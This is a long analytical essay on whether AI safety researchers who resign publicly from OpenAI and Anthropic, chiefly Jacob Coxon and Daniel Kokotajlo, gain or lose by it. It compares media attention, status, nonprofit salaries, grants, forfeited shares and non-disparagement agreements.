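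People who resign after Coxon may expect a larger audience than Coxon did. Adding Coxon's 150 million to the figures for Leike and Sharma raises the average audience from about 3.5 million to 52 million. The median is still only 6.1 million, and a researcher who understood how cascades work would give it more weight than the average. But people tend to remember the most extreme case, so hopes of fame may play a larger part in a public resignation in 2027 than they did in Coxon's.

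### What the attention led to

A Wikipedia article about Coxon appeared the day after his post. He spoke to the Wall Street Journal, TIME, Wired and Axios, and appeared on Fox News and CNN. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) quoted from an interview with CBS News. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. In the following weeks he addressed the New York City Council and took part in the public conversation at Stanford. In November he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI systems that can build their successors without human help.

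Politicians responded too. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" development of AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo noted.

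Fame could weaken the evidence of a resignation more than political influence would. Someone who thought AI was safe might still enjoy being on television, so fame could attract people who do not believe their own warnings. The prospect of slowing AI development would appeal mainly to people who think AI is dangerous, so it gives an insincere researcher little reason to leave.

Coxon's interviews are also some evidence about his motives. According to Exame, he told Fox News that the risk of current models taking control was still minimal. Someone who mainly wanted to stay in the news would have had good reason to leave that out.

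By November he was more combative. He told AFP that Anthropic was planning to let AI systems improve themselves as early as 2027, and that it should refuse to do so. He also said that only political action would slow the companies down, and that there was not enough time for the safety research he would have liked to do. Two months as a public critic may have made him more combative, but someone who believed from the start that time was short would also behave this way.

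Other leavers made less use of the attention they received. Sharma said he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. If he meant it, he was giving up the interviews and invitations that might have followed his letter, so a wish for fame is a poor explanation of his resignation. The letter is harder to interpret, because he could have left without publishing anything but chose to post it on X. He also wrote, as Futurism reported, that he wanted to devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", which suggests he did not intend to stay silent. Even so, his plan to study poetry suggests that he was not looking for a career as a critic of AI.

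Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, the year after he left Google, for his earlier work on neural networks. Such honours are easy to misread as rewards for leaving. The prize made his warnings more prominent, but it was not a reason to resign. He was already famous in his field and could have found an audience at any time.

### Respect for people who leave and people who stay

Someone who resigns can also gain standing among AI safety advocates, which can last longer than media attention. Coxon told Wired that he admired *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop that Kokotajlo's forecasting group published after he left OpenAI. Coxon said he might produce similar "independent commentary". According to Hindustan Times, he had taken note when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI. So before he resigned, he knew of at least one former colleague who had become an influential critic.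 He could have imagined a similar future for himself, but this doesn't show that he left to pursue it.

Members of the community also admire people who work at the companies. A forum post, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, described safety work at a leading AI company as "arguably even more prestigious and high status now than it used to be". It added that former employees generally have good prospects and that a wide range of people respect their opinions. If this is right, much of a leaver's standing comes from having worked at the company rather than from speaking out, and people who leave quietly keep that part of it.

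In the early 2010s, companies such as DeepMind, now part of Google, already offered safety-minded researchers more resources and prestige than universities could, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A researcher who leaves a safety team therefore gives up some status as well as a salary. This may apply to Coxon, who had moved from training models to researching how to make them safer a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal. He had not had time to build a reputation in the role, but many people in the AI safety community would have wanted it.

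In *Agrippa's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Agrippa asked why the community would attach status to work that it believes could be disastrous. Agrippa compared taking such a job to lobbying for the nuclear arms industry and argued for ostracising people who do so. Agrippa also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, for advertising jobs at OpenAI.

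Agrippa was complaining that the community did not stigmatize work at AI companies, so the post is better evidence that working at one carried status than that leaving one did. If many people shared Agrippa's view, the expected reward for leaving would be larger than it first appears, because leaving would remove a stigma as well as earn admiration.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Both forum posts give impressions of what other people admired, without measuring it. People who feel strongly are also more likely to post, so a forum can make a minority opinion seem common. Groups may also differ, with the critic network admiring people who leave and safety researchers admiring colleagues who stay and do good work. A sceptic who claims that Coxon left for status needs to explain whose respect he wanted and why he would have valued it more than the respect he already had.

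People who resign can also lose this standing. At Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he was keeping his OpenAI shares if he believed the company's technology threatened humanity. Coxon agreed that giving them up would give him the moral high ground, but said "I like money, bro", according to NDTV. People ridiculed him on social media, and within days he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

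The two responses are mixed evidence of how much he cared about his reputation. Someone who cared about it above all would have promised the money on stage, where it would have impressed people most. But he changed his mind after people mocked him, so he cared at least somewhat about what they thought. The donation could also improve his standing with the organisations that receive it. All this happened two months after he resigned, though, and it is better evidence of the pressures on a well-known critic than of why he left.

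Leaving can reduce a researcher's influence inside the company, even if it increases their influence outside. They can no longer raise an objection with a manager or work directly on the latest models. Partly for this reason, Coxon came to doubt whether he had made the right choice. He may also have risked friendships, because in a small community a researcher's friends are often colleagues. But he has not said that he lost any, and many people at the two former employers whose staff he knew best share his fears.

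### Whether people have to leave to gain recognition

Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon shows that employees can attract attention without giving up their jobs, salaries or shares. In the reply that Stanciuc quoted, Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Forlini, Gizmodo and Exame mentioned his agreement, and Stanciuc treated it as no less newsworthy than the resignation.

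Marks also supported Coxon and stayed at Anthropic, although his comments received less coverage. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors the company's AI agents, went further than Hubinger; the Free Press Journal reported that he put the risk of extinction at 70 percent unless governments regulated AI more strictly or the companies coordinated a slowdown. Lichtenberg listed Benton as another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, but Benton had already left for METR, so he is not an example of someone who spoke out and stayed.

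Joining an AI company can attract public attention, just as leaving one can. When Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, announced in May 2026 that he was joining Anthropic, his post received nearly 3 million views within an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Sharma's resignation from Anthropic had received about 1 million views in two days. Karpathy was already famous, which probably explains most of the difference.

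These cases do not show that Coxon could have had the same audience by staying. Journalists quoted Hubinger largely because he was responding to a resignation that was already news and because he leads the team that works on the problem. A junior pretraining researcher who posted the same warning and went back to work would probably have attracted little notice. The reward for leaving is the attention a person gets beyond what they could have had by speaking out and staying. That difference was probably large for Coxon but might be small for Hubinger.

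The attention a researcher gains by resigning also depends on how much public criticism the employer tolerates. Hubinger and Marks could publicly agree with Coxon, and their chief executive soon said much the same. If a senior safety researcher resigned from a company that allowed this, a wish to be heard would not explain much, because the researcher could already speak publicly and expect people to listen. At a company that punished employees for public criticism, resigning would bring a larger gain in attention, but it might also be the only way a worried employee could warn the public.

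## Jobs, grants and investment money after leaving

Some people who left AI companies took jobs at nonprofits or started organisations that depend on grants. Others joined rival companies or raised money from investors. To judge whether someone gained financially by leaving publicly, we need to compare their new income with what they would have earned by staying and what they could have earned by leaving quietly. If they could have had the same job after leaving quietly, the job may help explain why they left but not why they warned the public.

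### Nonprofit jobs

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote on 11 September that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more immediately. Benton had already arranged his new job when he published his warning, so METR can't have hired him as a reward for it, though he may have guessed that his new colleagues would approve.

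METR pays well for a nonprofit. It says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs". Two websites that collect pay data allow a rough check, although their figures for the companies differ. The table compares figures from JobsRadar's *Research Scientist salaries* and Zero G Talent's *Research Scientist Compensation Across Frontier Tech* with the ranges in two METR job advertisements. It also includes pay at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, from a tax filing published by ProPublica.

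| Employer and post | Annual salary, without shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist (median) | $425,000 | JobsRadar |
| Anthropic, research scientist (median) | $300,000 | Zero G Talent |
| OpenAI, research scientist (median) | $343,250 | JobsRadar |
| OpenAI, research scientist (median) | $295,000 | Zero G Talent |
| METR, recent advertisement | $250,000–$450,000 | METR |
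| METR, older advertisement | $158,000–$276,000 | METR |
| Future of Life Institute, executive director | $466,686 | ProPublica |
| Future of Life Institute, five other senior staff | $128,169–$221,340 | ProPublica |

The middle of METR's recent salary range is $350,000, which is between the two estimates of the typical Anthropic salary. METR also wrote in its recent advertisement that it might pay exceptional researchers much more. Benton may therefore have taken little or no cut in salary. But these figures exclude shares, which METR can't offer because a nonprofit has no owners. Shares are the main reason a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can expect to earn more than one at METR.

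Advocacy groups generally pay less. A researcher who became a policy director at the Future of Life Institute on the salary in that filing, about $153,000, would earn roughly half the lower estimate for Anthropic. The executive director earned as much as many researchers at AI companies, but each organisation has only one executive director.

METR's salaries also seem to have risen. Both ends of the salary range in the recent advertisement are about 60 percent higher than in one from some years earlier, though the two jobs may not be equally senior. A researcher who leaves a company for METR now probably gives up less salary than one who did so when METR was new.

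METR seems to be paying for skill. Its advertisement is for someone who can judge other people's research, notice when it is going wrong and keep the organisation's leaders informed. A researcher who left Anthropic without saying anything publicly could apply for the same post on the same terms. METR also needs AI companies' cooperation to examine their unreleased models, so it has some reason to be wary of applicants known mainly for attacking those companies.

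Benton's new job is more relevant to what he has said since he left. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reported that Benton wanted companies to disclose safety incidents and near misses, meet minimum standards, and have independent assessors confirm that they do. METR carries out independent assessments, so his proposals would create more demand for his employer's work. It is reasonable to consider this when weighing his policy advice. But people often choose jobs that match what they already believe, and Benton may have wanted independent assessment long before he applied to METR.

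### Grants to organisations that leavers start

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is the main example of a grant-funded organisation led by someone who left an AI company in protest. AI Futures Project says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The fund uses a panel of evaluators to recommend which grants Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic, should make.

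Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that criticises the groups that promoted Coxon's resignation, says the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project in 2024 and more than $2 million "across two entries" in 2025. The totals are right. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $505,000, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000. However, the 2025 sum is a single entry, and $500,000 of it is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. The remaining $1,535,000 did not depend on other donors. According to both announcements, some recommendations may never become grants.

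Kokotajlo cannot treat this money as his own. The AI Futures Project is a charity under American tax law, so it can pay him, as its founder, a reasonable salary but cannot give him the surplus. Its grants also have to cover other people's salaries and its running costs. If the project closed, its remaining assets would have to go to another charitable or public purpose.

A grant to the project is different from a salary, so the headline figure of $2 million is a poor guide to what Kokotajlo takes home. According to figures Siviq collected from one of the project's tax filings, it spent $184,661 on all salaries and benefits in a year when it listed five people, including Kokotajlo, as officers or researchers. It started that year with nothing and ended it with $534,093 in net assets. Even if Kokotajlo had received the whole $184,661, he would have earned little more than half of JobsRadar's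 median for a research scientist at OpenAI. The project was new, so the filing may cover only a few months of work, and his salary may have risen since.

Grants do give founders more freedom. Kokotajlo can choose his own research questions, hire people to help him and speak without asking an employer's permission. Some researchers would accept a large pay cut for that, so it counts as a reward even though its monetary value can't be calculated.

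It is harder to say how much of the money he owes to his public exit. The project's website mentions that he called for more transparency when he left OpenAI, so the exit serves as one of his credentials there, but it also mentions a forecast of AI progress that he wrote in 2021, before he joined the company. Donors could have valued him as a forecaster even if he had left quietly. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute. Neither organization began with a resignation from an AI company, so critics of AI development can evidently raise millions without one.

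The timing also suggests that donors were responding to the project's work. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI was already public when the fund made its 2024 recommendation. The 2025 recommendation, which came after the project published *AI 2027*, was four times as large. Most of the increase came from the evaluators on the fund's main panel, whose share rose from $71,000 to $1,530,000.

Still, these donors, unlike METR, are paying for public argument. Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page, describes plans to meet members of Congress and appear on major podcasts, as well as to improve the forecasts. It calls a donation "a bet on our team". A well-known former insider is more useful for such work than an equally good but unknown forecaster, so a public exit probably helps a founder raise money.

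Kokotajlo could not have counted on donor support when he resigned in April 2024, but by September 2026 Coxon could look up how Kokotajlo had fared. Mint reports that the two men met before Coxon left and that Kokotajlo told Coxon he was right to quit. There is no report that Kokotajlo offered him a job, but Coxon at least knew that donors were willing to support an organisation run by a former colleague.

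Future leavers may expect even more. EA Funds, a grantmaker linked to effective altruism, is starting a new fund for AI safety and governance because it expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. If it is right, an experienced researcher who wants to start a nonprofit will find it easier to raise money in 2027 than Kokotajlo did. Researchers would then lose less, on balance, by leaving, whether or not they publicly criticise their employers.

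### Rival companies and start-ups

A researcher who moves to another AI company can keep a similar salary and receive new shares. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, within two weeks of criticising OpenAI, and went on to lead alignment research there. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported in January 2026 that Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI, was moving to Anthropic to work under him.

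Leike's pay at Anthropic is not public, but he probably did not suffer financially. According to The Standard, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, so anyone who received shares in 2024 and kept them is probably rich now. Leike could not have foreseen this in May 2024. Staying at OpenAI might also have made him rich, since a private funding round in November 2026 reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion.

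Leike's quick move to Anthropic weakens the argument that he should be taken seriously because he sacrificed his career. He was very employable, and he may already have been talking to Anthropic when he resigned. Anthropic may also have liked the publicity from his criticism, since it competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more safety-conscious company. But he had jointly led OpenAI's best-known safety team, and Anthropic would surely have wanted to hire him even if he had said nothing. Vallone got a job on the same team at Anthropic, and The Decoder did not report any criticism of OpenAI from her. Leike's motives also matter less to his complaint about computing power, because OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it.

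Ilya Sutskever, who left in the same week, co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. He had left quietly and praised OpenAI's leaders, so he wasn't rewarded for a public exit, but his case shows that a researcher can attract investors without criticising anyone. His investors were betting that one of the most celebrated scientists in the field could build something valuable, and a public attack on his former employer would have given them little extra reason to invest.

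Coxon is less well placed to follow either of them. He did not have a reputation like Sutskever's. Unlike Leike, who criticised only the company he was leaving, Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have made two of the employers most able to match his old pay unwilling to hire him.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund

People who argue that leaving an AI company can be lucrative sometimes cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and now runs a hedge fund. In 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum listed him, Leike and Kokotajlo among seven safety-focused people who had left OpenAI since the board tried to remove Altman.

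Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI dismissed him. If so, he did not choose to give up his job, and his departure was not a public exit, although he later spoke publicly about it. His earnings are not evidence of what a researcher expects to gain by resigning in protest. Including him in an average would be especially misleading because a successful fund manager can earn far more than everyone else in the comparison combined.

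Investors also have different aims from the critic network. They pay a fund manager to predict which companies will become more valuable, usually through a yearly fee and a share of any profits. A fund that bets on rapid growth in AI would tend to lose money if governments forced the industry to slow down, as Coxon hopes they will. Public essays about the future of AI may help a manager attract investors, but investors have no obvious reason to pay extra for criticism of a former employer.

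His career is still relevant to researchers thinking of leaving, because it shows that knowledge gained at an AI company can be valuable to investors. Coxon traded commodities before he joined OpenAI. He could probably have gone back to trading and earned more than most nonprofits pay, without making any public statement about AI.

### Coxon's income since September 2026

In the weeks after he resigned, Coxon said he would devote himself to raising public awareness of AI, according to Veja's *Quem é o pesquisador que deixou a Anthropic*. On 5 October he testified in New York at the request of Julie Menin, the Speaker of the City Council. By November he was planning to work for a nonprofit.

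The English and French versions of his November interview with AFP differ on what he would do there. According to The Standard, he was considering AI safety research, while according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he was considering "recherche en prospective" (research about possible futures). The French version makes more sense, since he said in the same interview that there was not enough time left for safety research. It would also match his earlier interest in work like Kokotajlo's.

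None of these reports names an employer or says who, if anyone, has paid him since September. After three years at OpenAI, he may be living on savings. He has not said which AI safety organisations will receive the value of his OpenAI shares. If he later worked for one of them, some of the money might return to him as salary, but it would be money he had given away.

Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) makes the most specific claim about outside help. Citing unnamed sources, it claimed that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. Nobody has confirmed this, and the post announcing the story did not say who paid the firm. If the claim is true, Coxon received a service that normally costs money, which would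 have made his publicity campaign easier but would not have covered his living expenses.

Amuse on X also mentions a scholarship of roughly $20,000 that Coxon is said to have received in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, a foundation that supports AI safety work. According to the newsletter, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited the scholarship when suggesting that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. It makes little sense as payment for leaving, because it is less than a month's pay at JobsRadar's median for Anthropic and he would have received it before he joined any AI company.

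### Offers of support before anyone leaves

A promise made before a resignation is the clearest kind of expected reward. In May 2024, a commenter in the forum thread about Leike's and Sutskever's departures suggested such a promise, a guarantee to cover the legal fees of former OpenAI staff who broke their non-disclosure agreements. Someone replied that a court might also order the staff to pay damages, possibly far more than they owned.

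People on the forum then discussed whether an organisation could have a policy of supporting people who ruined themselves financially in this way. One difficulty was that OpenAI might sue it for encouraging employees to break their contracts, particularly if the organisation had promised the money in advance. Paying people afterwards through a carefully written trust seemed safer. The thread does not show that anybody acted on these suggestions.

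The legally safer arrangement would also influence a researcher's decision less, at least until a trust had supported enough people for others to expect the same support.

Help with legal costs works more like insurance than payment. Suppose a researcher sees a 5 percent chance of having to pay $2 million in damages and legal fees. A full guarantee would remove that expected loss of $100,000, but the researcher would still lose the old salary. Such a guarantee makes speaking out less costly but cannot make it profitable. Income support could make it profitable, but only if it exceeded what the researcher would have earned by staying.

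The money available for such support seems small. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 for OAISIS, a group that helps people inside AI companies who are considering whether to raise concerns. A German whistleblower charity was to receive the money on its behalf. The recommendation was for general support, so there is no reason to think much of it would go to individuals. Even the full amount would be less than one Anthropic researcher's salary for a year.

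### A four-year comparison

We can illustrate how much these routes might pay with a hypothetical researcher who has worked at Anthropic for four months on a salary of $425,000. The company has also promised shares worth $2 million over four years, none of which the researcher has earned yet. We ignore taxes and assume that salaries and the share price stay the same and that any new job starts immediately.

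The $2 million is a guess, but it is probably not too high for a researcher at Anthropic, because Boursorama reported that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires when the company went public. However, many of them had worked there much longer than he had.

| Choice | Salary over four years | Shares | Total | Difference from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Anthropic | $1.7 million | $2.0 million | $3.7 million | None |
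| Join a rival on the same terms | $1.7 million | $2.0 million | $3.7 million | None |
| METR, at $450,000 | $1.8 million | None | $1.8 million | −$1.9 million |
| METR, at $350,000 | $1.4 million | None | $1.4 million | −$2.3 million |
| Advocacy nonprofit, at $150,000 | $0.6 million | None | $0.6 million | −$3.1 million |

A researcher who took the METR job at $350,000 would need another $575,000 a year, perhaps from speeches or a book, to earn as much as by staying at Anthropic. A METR salary of $450,000 would exceed Anthropic's pay only if the shares were worth less than $100,000 in total.

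The result does not depend much on which salary estimate we use. With Zero G Talent's figure of $300,000 for Anthropic, the METR job at $350,000 pays $200,000 more in salary over four years, but the researcher still ends up $1.8 million behind because of the shares. With the original salary estimate, staying pays $700,000 more than METR even if the shares lose 80 percent of their value.

A researcher who resigns without a new job also might not get the one they want. If they think they are equally likely to work for METR at $350,000 a year or for an advocacy nonprofit at $150,000, they can expect to earn $1 million over four years, $2.7 million less than if they stayed.

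The researcher could match Anthropic's pay by starting an investment fund that earned them $925,000 a year. If the fund charged investors 2 percent a year and the founder kept half of that fee after expenses, it would need to manage about $93 million. Few junior researchers could raise that much, but a famous researcher might, and a share of the fund's profits could bring the founder far more.

These comparisons explain the decision to leave better than the decision to speak. Someone who has already decided to leave is choosing between a public warning and a quiet exit. A warning could be profitable if it led to a book contract or helped to persuade a donor, but it might also put off employers. Suppose a researcher would work for METR at $350,000 if a rival company didn't hire them, and a warning cuts the chance of the rival job by ten percentage points. The expected loss is a tenth of the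 $2.3 million difference between the two jobs, or $230,000. A researcher who expected to gain less than that from a book or a grant would do better financially to stay silent.

On these assumptions, a rival company can match the pay for staying, and a better offer or a successful fund could exceed it. But companies and investors mainly want talent, and they would have hired or backed most of the same people without any public criticism. The donors who value criticism support nonprofits, which usually pay much less than an AI company once shares are included. Their money can help someone who already wants to leave afford a public exit, and it may persuade a researcher who is close to quitting. But it is a poor explanation for why someone who was happy at Anthropic and wanted to be rich would resign and denounce the company.

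## What public leavers give up or risk

Most of the money in the four-year comparison goes to people who stay, whatever they say in public. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a nonprofit without criticizing the company loses the same salary and shares as one who leaves with a public warning. Those losses are good evidence that the person badly wanted to leave but weaker evidence of why, because a researcher who was exhausted or had quarrelled with a manager would lose just as much.

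People who speak out risk legal threats, personal abuse and being turned down by future employers. These risks are harder to measure than lost shares, but only people who speak out face them, so taking them is better evidence that a warning is sincere.

### Coxon's shares

Coxon's best-known sacrifice was the Anthropic shares he gave up by leaving two months before any of them would have vested. Mills contrasted him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. The value of Coxon's grant is not public, so outsiders can't measure his loss.

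The size of such a loss depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher has the $2 million grant from the four-year comparison, which vests evenly after a six-month cliff, and leaves after four months. Compared with staying for four years, leaving then costs the whole $2 million. But a researcher who had already decided to leave could have waited two more months, kept $250,000 (an eighth of the grant) and earned about $70,000 more in salary.

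The smaller figure is better evidence of Coxon's motives. Someone who planned to resign anyway and mainly wanted money would have waited until November. Coxon already had reason to expect the shares to be valuable, since Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing in June.

A sceptic could reply that the forfeited shares made Coxon's warning more persuasive. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, and someone who hoped to build a career on the warning might have thought it worth $250,000 to be able to say that. But in early September that would have been a poor bet, because earlier leavers had attracted far smaller audiences and most advocacy jobs paid much less than Anthropic.

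Unvested shares can also become more valuable after a researcher leaves. Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If an OpenAI researcher had given up $2 million of unvested shares in March, those shares would be worth about $3.3 million at the new valuation. Dilution would lower that figure somewhat, because each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company when it issues new ones. If new shares made up 5 percent of the enlarged company, the grant would be worth about $3.1 million.

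The researcher could not have known this in March, so their motives should be judged by the value they expected then, which was probably closer to $2 million.

Coxon kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, which may have been worth more than the ones he gave up. According to Quartz, OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very highly paid people probably raise that average, so it is only a rough guide to what a researcher who joined through a residency would have received.

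Vested shares in a private company can be hard to turn into cash. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company and was trying not to think about OpenAI shares that he owned but could not yet sell. Coxon's OpenAI shares also gave him a financial reason to stay silent, because they would probably lose value if his warnings led governments to restrict AI development. That reason was small, since one person has little influence on a company's valuation. A 1 percent chance of losing half of a $2 million holding is an expected loss of only $10,000.

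### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

The shares that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024 had already vested. He could have left OpenAI quietly and kept them.

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign restrictive exit agreements since at least 2017, according to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Those who signed accepted a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, promised not to damage its finances or reputation in any other way, and took on unlimited personal liability for any such damage. OpenAI threatened to take back the vested shares of anyone who refused, or to make the shares impossible to sell.

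Employees had little time to get advice. In a second Vox article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Kelsey Piper described two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Vox also published company documents from April 2023 signed by Sam Altman, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known about the provision. Whether or not he had read every clause, employees had good reason to take the threat seriously.

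Kokotajlo described the exit paperwork in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode recorded later in 2024. He thought it was unlike anything a nonprofit devoted to benefiting humanity would use. He refused to sign it, so he was free to tell people it existed.

He and his wife made the decision together, and she shared the financial risk. In a LessWrong discussion started by a user called simeon_c, he estimated that the shares had been worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he clarified that the family had $15 left for every $85 it gave up.

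TIME valued the shares at about $2 million. If both estimates are right, the family owned only about $350,000 besides the shares.

He was paying to keep the option of criticising OpenAI later, but he did not yet know exactly what he wanted to say, and he wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention". Fame is an unlikely motive, because a person who wanted attention would have had something ready to say.

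The terms became a scandal in May 2024, when Piper's first article appeared. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that the strength of the reaction surprised him. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that a spokesperson told CNBC the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then.

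Kokotajlo kept his shares, so the retellings that say or imply he lost the money are wrong. 80,000 Hours accurately describes him as having risked millions of dollars. Keeping the shares should not count against him, because he could not have relied on that when he refused. He may have thought that OpenAI might back down or that a court might side with him. But even if he put the chance of that at 50 percent, his expected loss was $1 million, nearly three times what his family owned apart from the shares.

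| | Kokotajlo, 2024 | Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at stake | Vested OpenAI shares | Unvested Anthropic shares |
| Why they were at risk | He refused to promise silence | He left before the vesting cliff |
| Would a quiet leaver have kept them? | Yes, by signing | No |
| Value | About $2 million | Undisclosed |
| Outcome | Kept | Lost |

Coxon actually lost shares, but Kokotajlo's decision is better evidence of wanting to be able to warn others. A researcher who was merely tired of OpenAI would have had no reason to risk most of their family's wealth for the right to criticise it.

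Commenters on LessWrong also discussed how to reward Kokotajlo's decision. simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders give him money or social recognition, partly to encourage future leavers to refuse such agreements. Someone else preferred to fund a legal challenge, because a court ruling would protect every employee, including those who never heard that donors might compensate them. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign, so these proposals cannot have influenced him. OpenAI's reversal soon removed most of the need for them.

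One participant argued that anyone who had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a major AI company, and especially a promise not to criticise it, should probably be ruled out of leadership positions in AI safety. Another replied that ordinary confidentiality agreements were harmless and only secret non-disparagement agreements were a serious problem. If many people in the community shared either view, signing could also damage a leaver's career, but only if they wanted to keep working in AI safety. Those leavers would lose slightly less by refusing to sign than the value of their shares suggests.

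Kokotajlo's refusal does not make his forecasts more accurate. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed an earlier Californian AI safety bill and thought some AI risks overblown, gave a better reason to take the forecasts seriously. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's concerns about catastrophe because Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had described the AI world of 2024 so well. Kokotajlo said his largest mistake in the essay was expecting much more AI-powered propaganda and censorship than had appeared. Outsiders can check that record without knowing anything about his finances.

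### Speaking after OpenAI's reversal

Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI after the reversal, could criticise the company publicly without the threat to vested shares that Kokotajlo had faced. Their warnings may be just as sincere as his, but their decision to speak is weaker evidence of that sincerity.

Suppose 100 people leave an AI company, and 30 of them are seriously worried about its technology. If speaking is safe and makes a person look principled, perhaps 90 percent of the worried leavers and 20 percent of the others will give a warning. Outsiders would then hear 27 sincere warnings and 14 insincere ones, so about two-thirds of the warnings would be sincere.

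Suppose 100 employees leave a company, 30 of them worried about safety, and the company threatens to take $2 million from anyone who speaks publicly. If 30 percent of the worried leavers and 1 percent of the others still give a warning, about 93 percent of the warnings are sincere, but the public hears from only nine of the 30 worried people. These numbers are invented, but whenever a threat silences most worried employees, the public loses many sincere warnings in exchange for greater confidence in the few it hears.

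The reversal also didn't cover everyone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, except those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Former staff who are still bound might be unable to say so. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that every former employee's silence is freely chosen, even after May 2024.

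A promise not to cancel shares is also less useful to someone who can't sell them. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had agreed to treat current and former employees alike in its share sales, which also weakened its ability to pressure former employees by restricting their sales.

Former employees became more willing to criticise OpenAI openly. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's nonprofit mission. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about his knowledge of company practices. Twelve people with vested shares would probably not have done this under the old agreements. The brief does not prove that the reversal caused them to speak, since the lawsuit also gave them an occasion to do so.

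### Lawsuits and lost jobs

Leavers who are free to criticise a company usually still have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo took on no new obligations when he left OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him. Coxon says he revealed no company secrets, which probably kept his legal risk low.

A leaver who publishes an internal safety report takes a much larger legal risk than one who says that AI might kill everyone. But outsiders can check the report for themselves. They most need evidence of sincerity for general warnings, which carry little legal risk.

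None of the researchers whose public exits are described here has reported being sued by a former employer over a warning. The best evidence of legal pressure is therefore of threats, which can silence people without a lawsuit. Employees who had signed an agreement with unlimited liability could not know in advance how much they might owe for a single interview.

People who help leavers can face pressure as well. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the company, as part of its litigation with Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said his subpoena covered his private messages with former OpenAI employees. Calvin had never worked at OpenAI, and subpoenas are a normal part of lawsuits, so this is not evidence that OpenAI punished its own leavers. But a former employee who read about it might have become more careful about who they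 talked to. There is no good public evidence that an AI company has put former safety researchers under surveillance.

Some employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns internally. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI and shared it with the board after a serious incident, and that the company later dismissed him for leaking information. He says the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential. The dismissal is disputed and this is only his side, but if he is right, some employees take a risk by speaking up even before they decide to leave.

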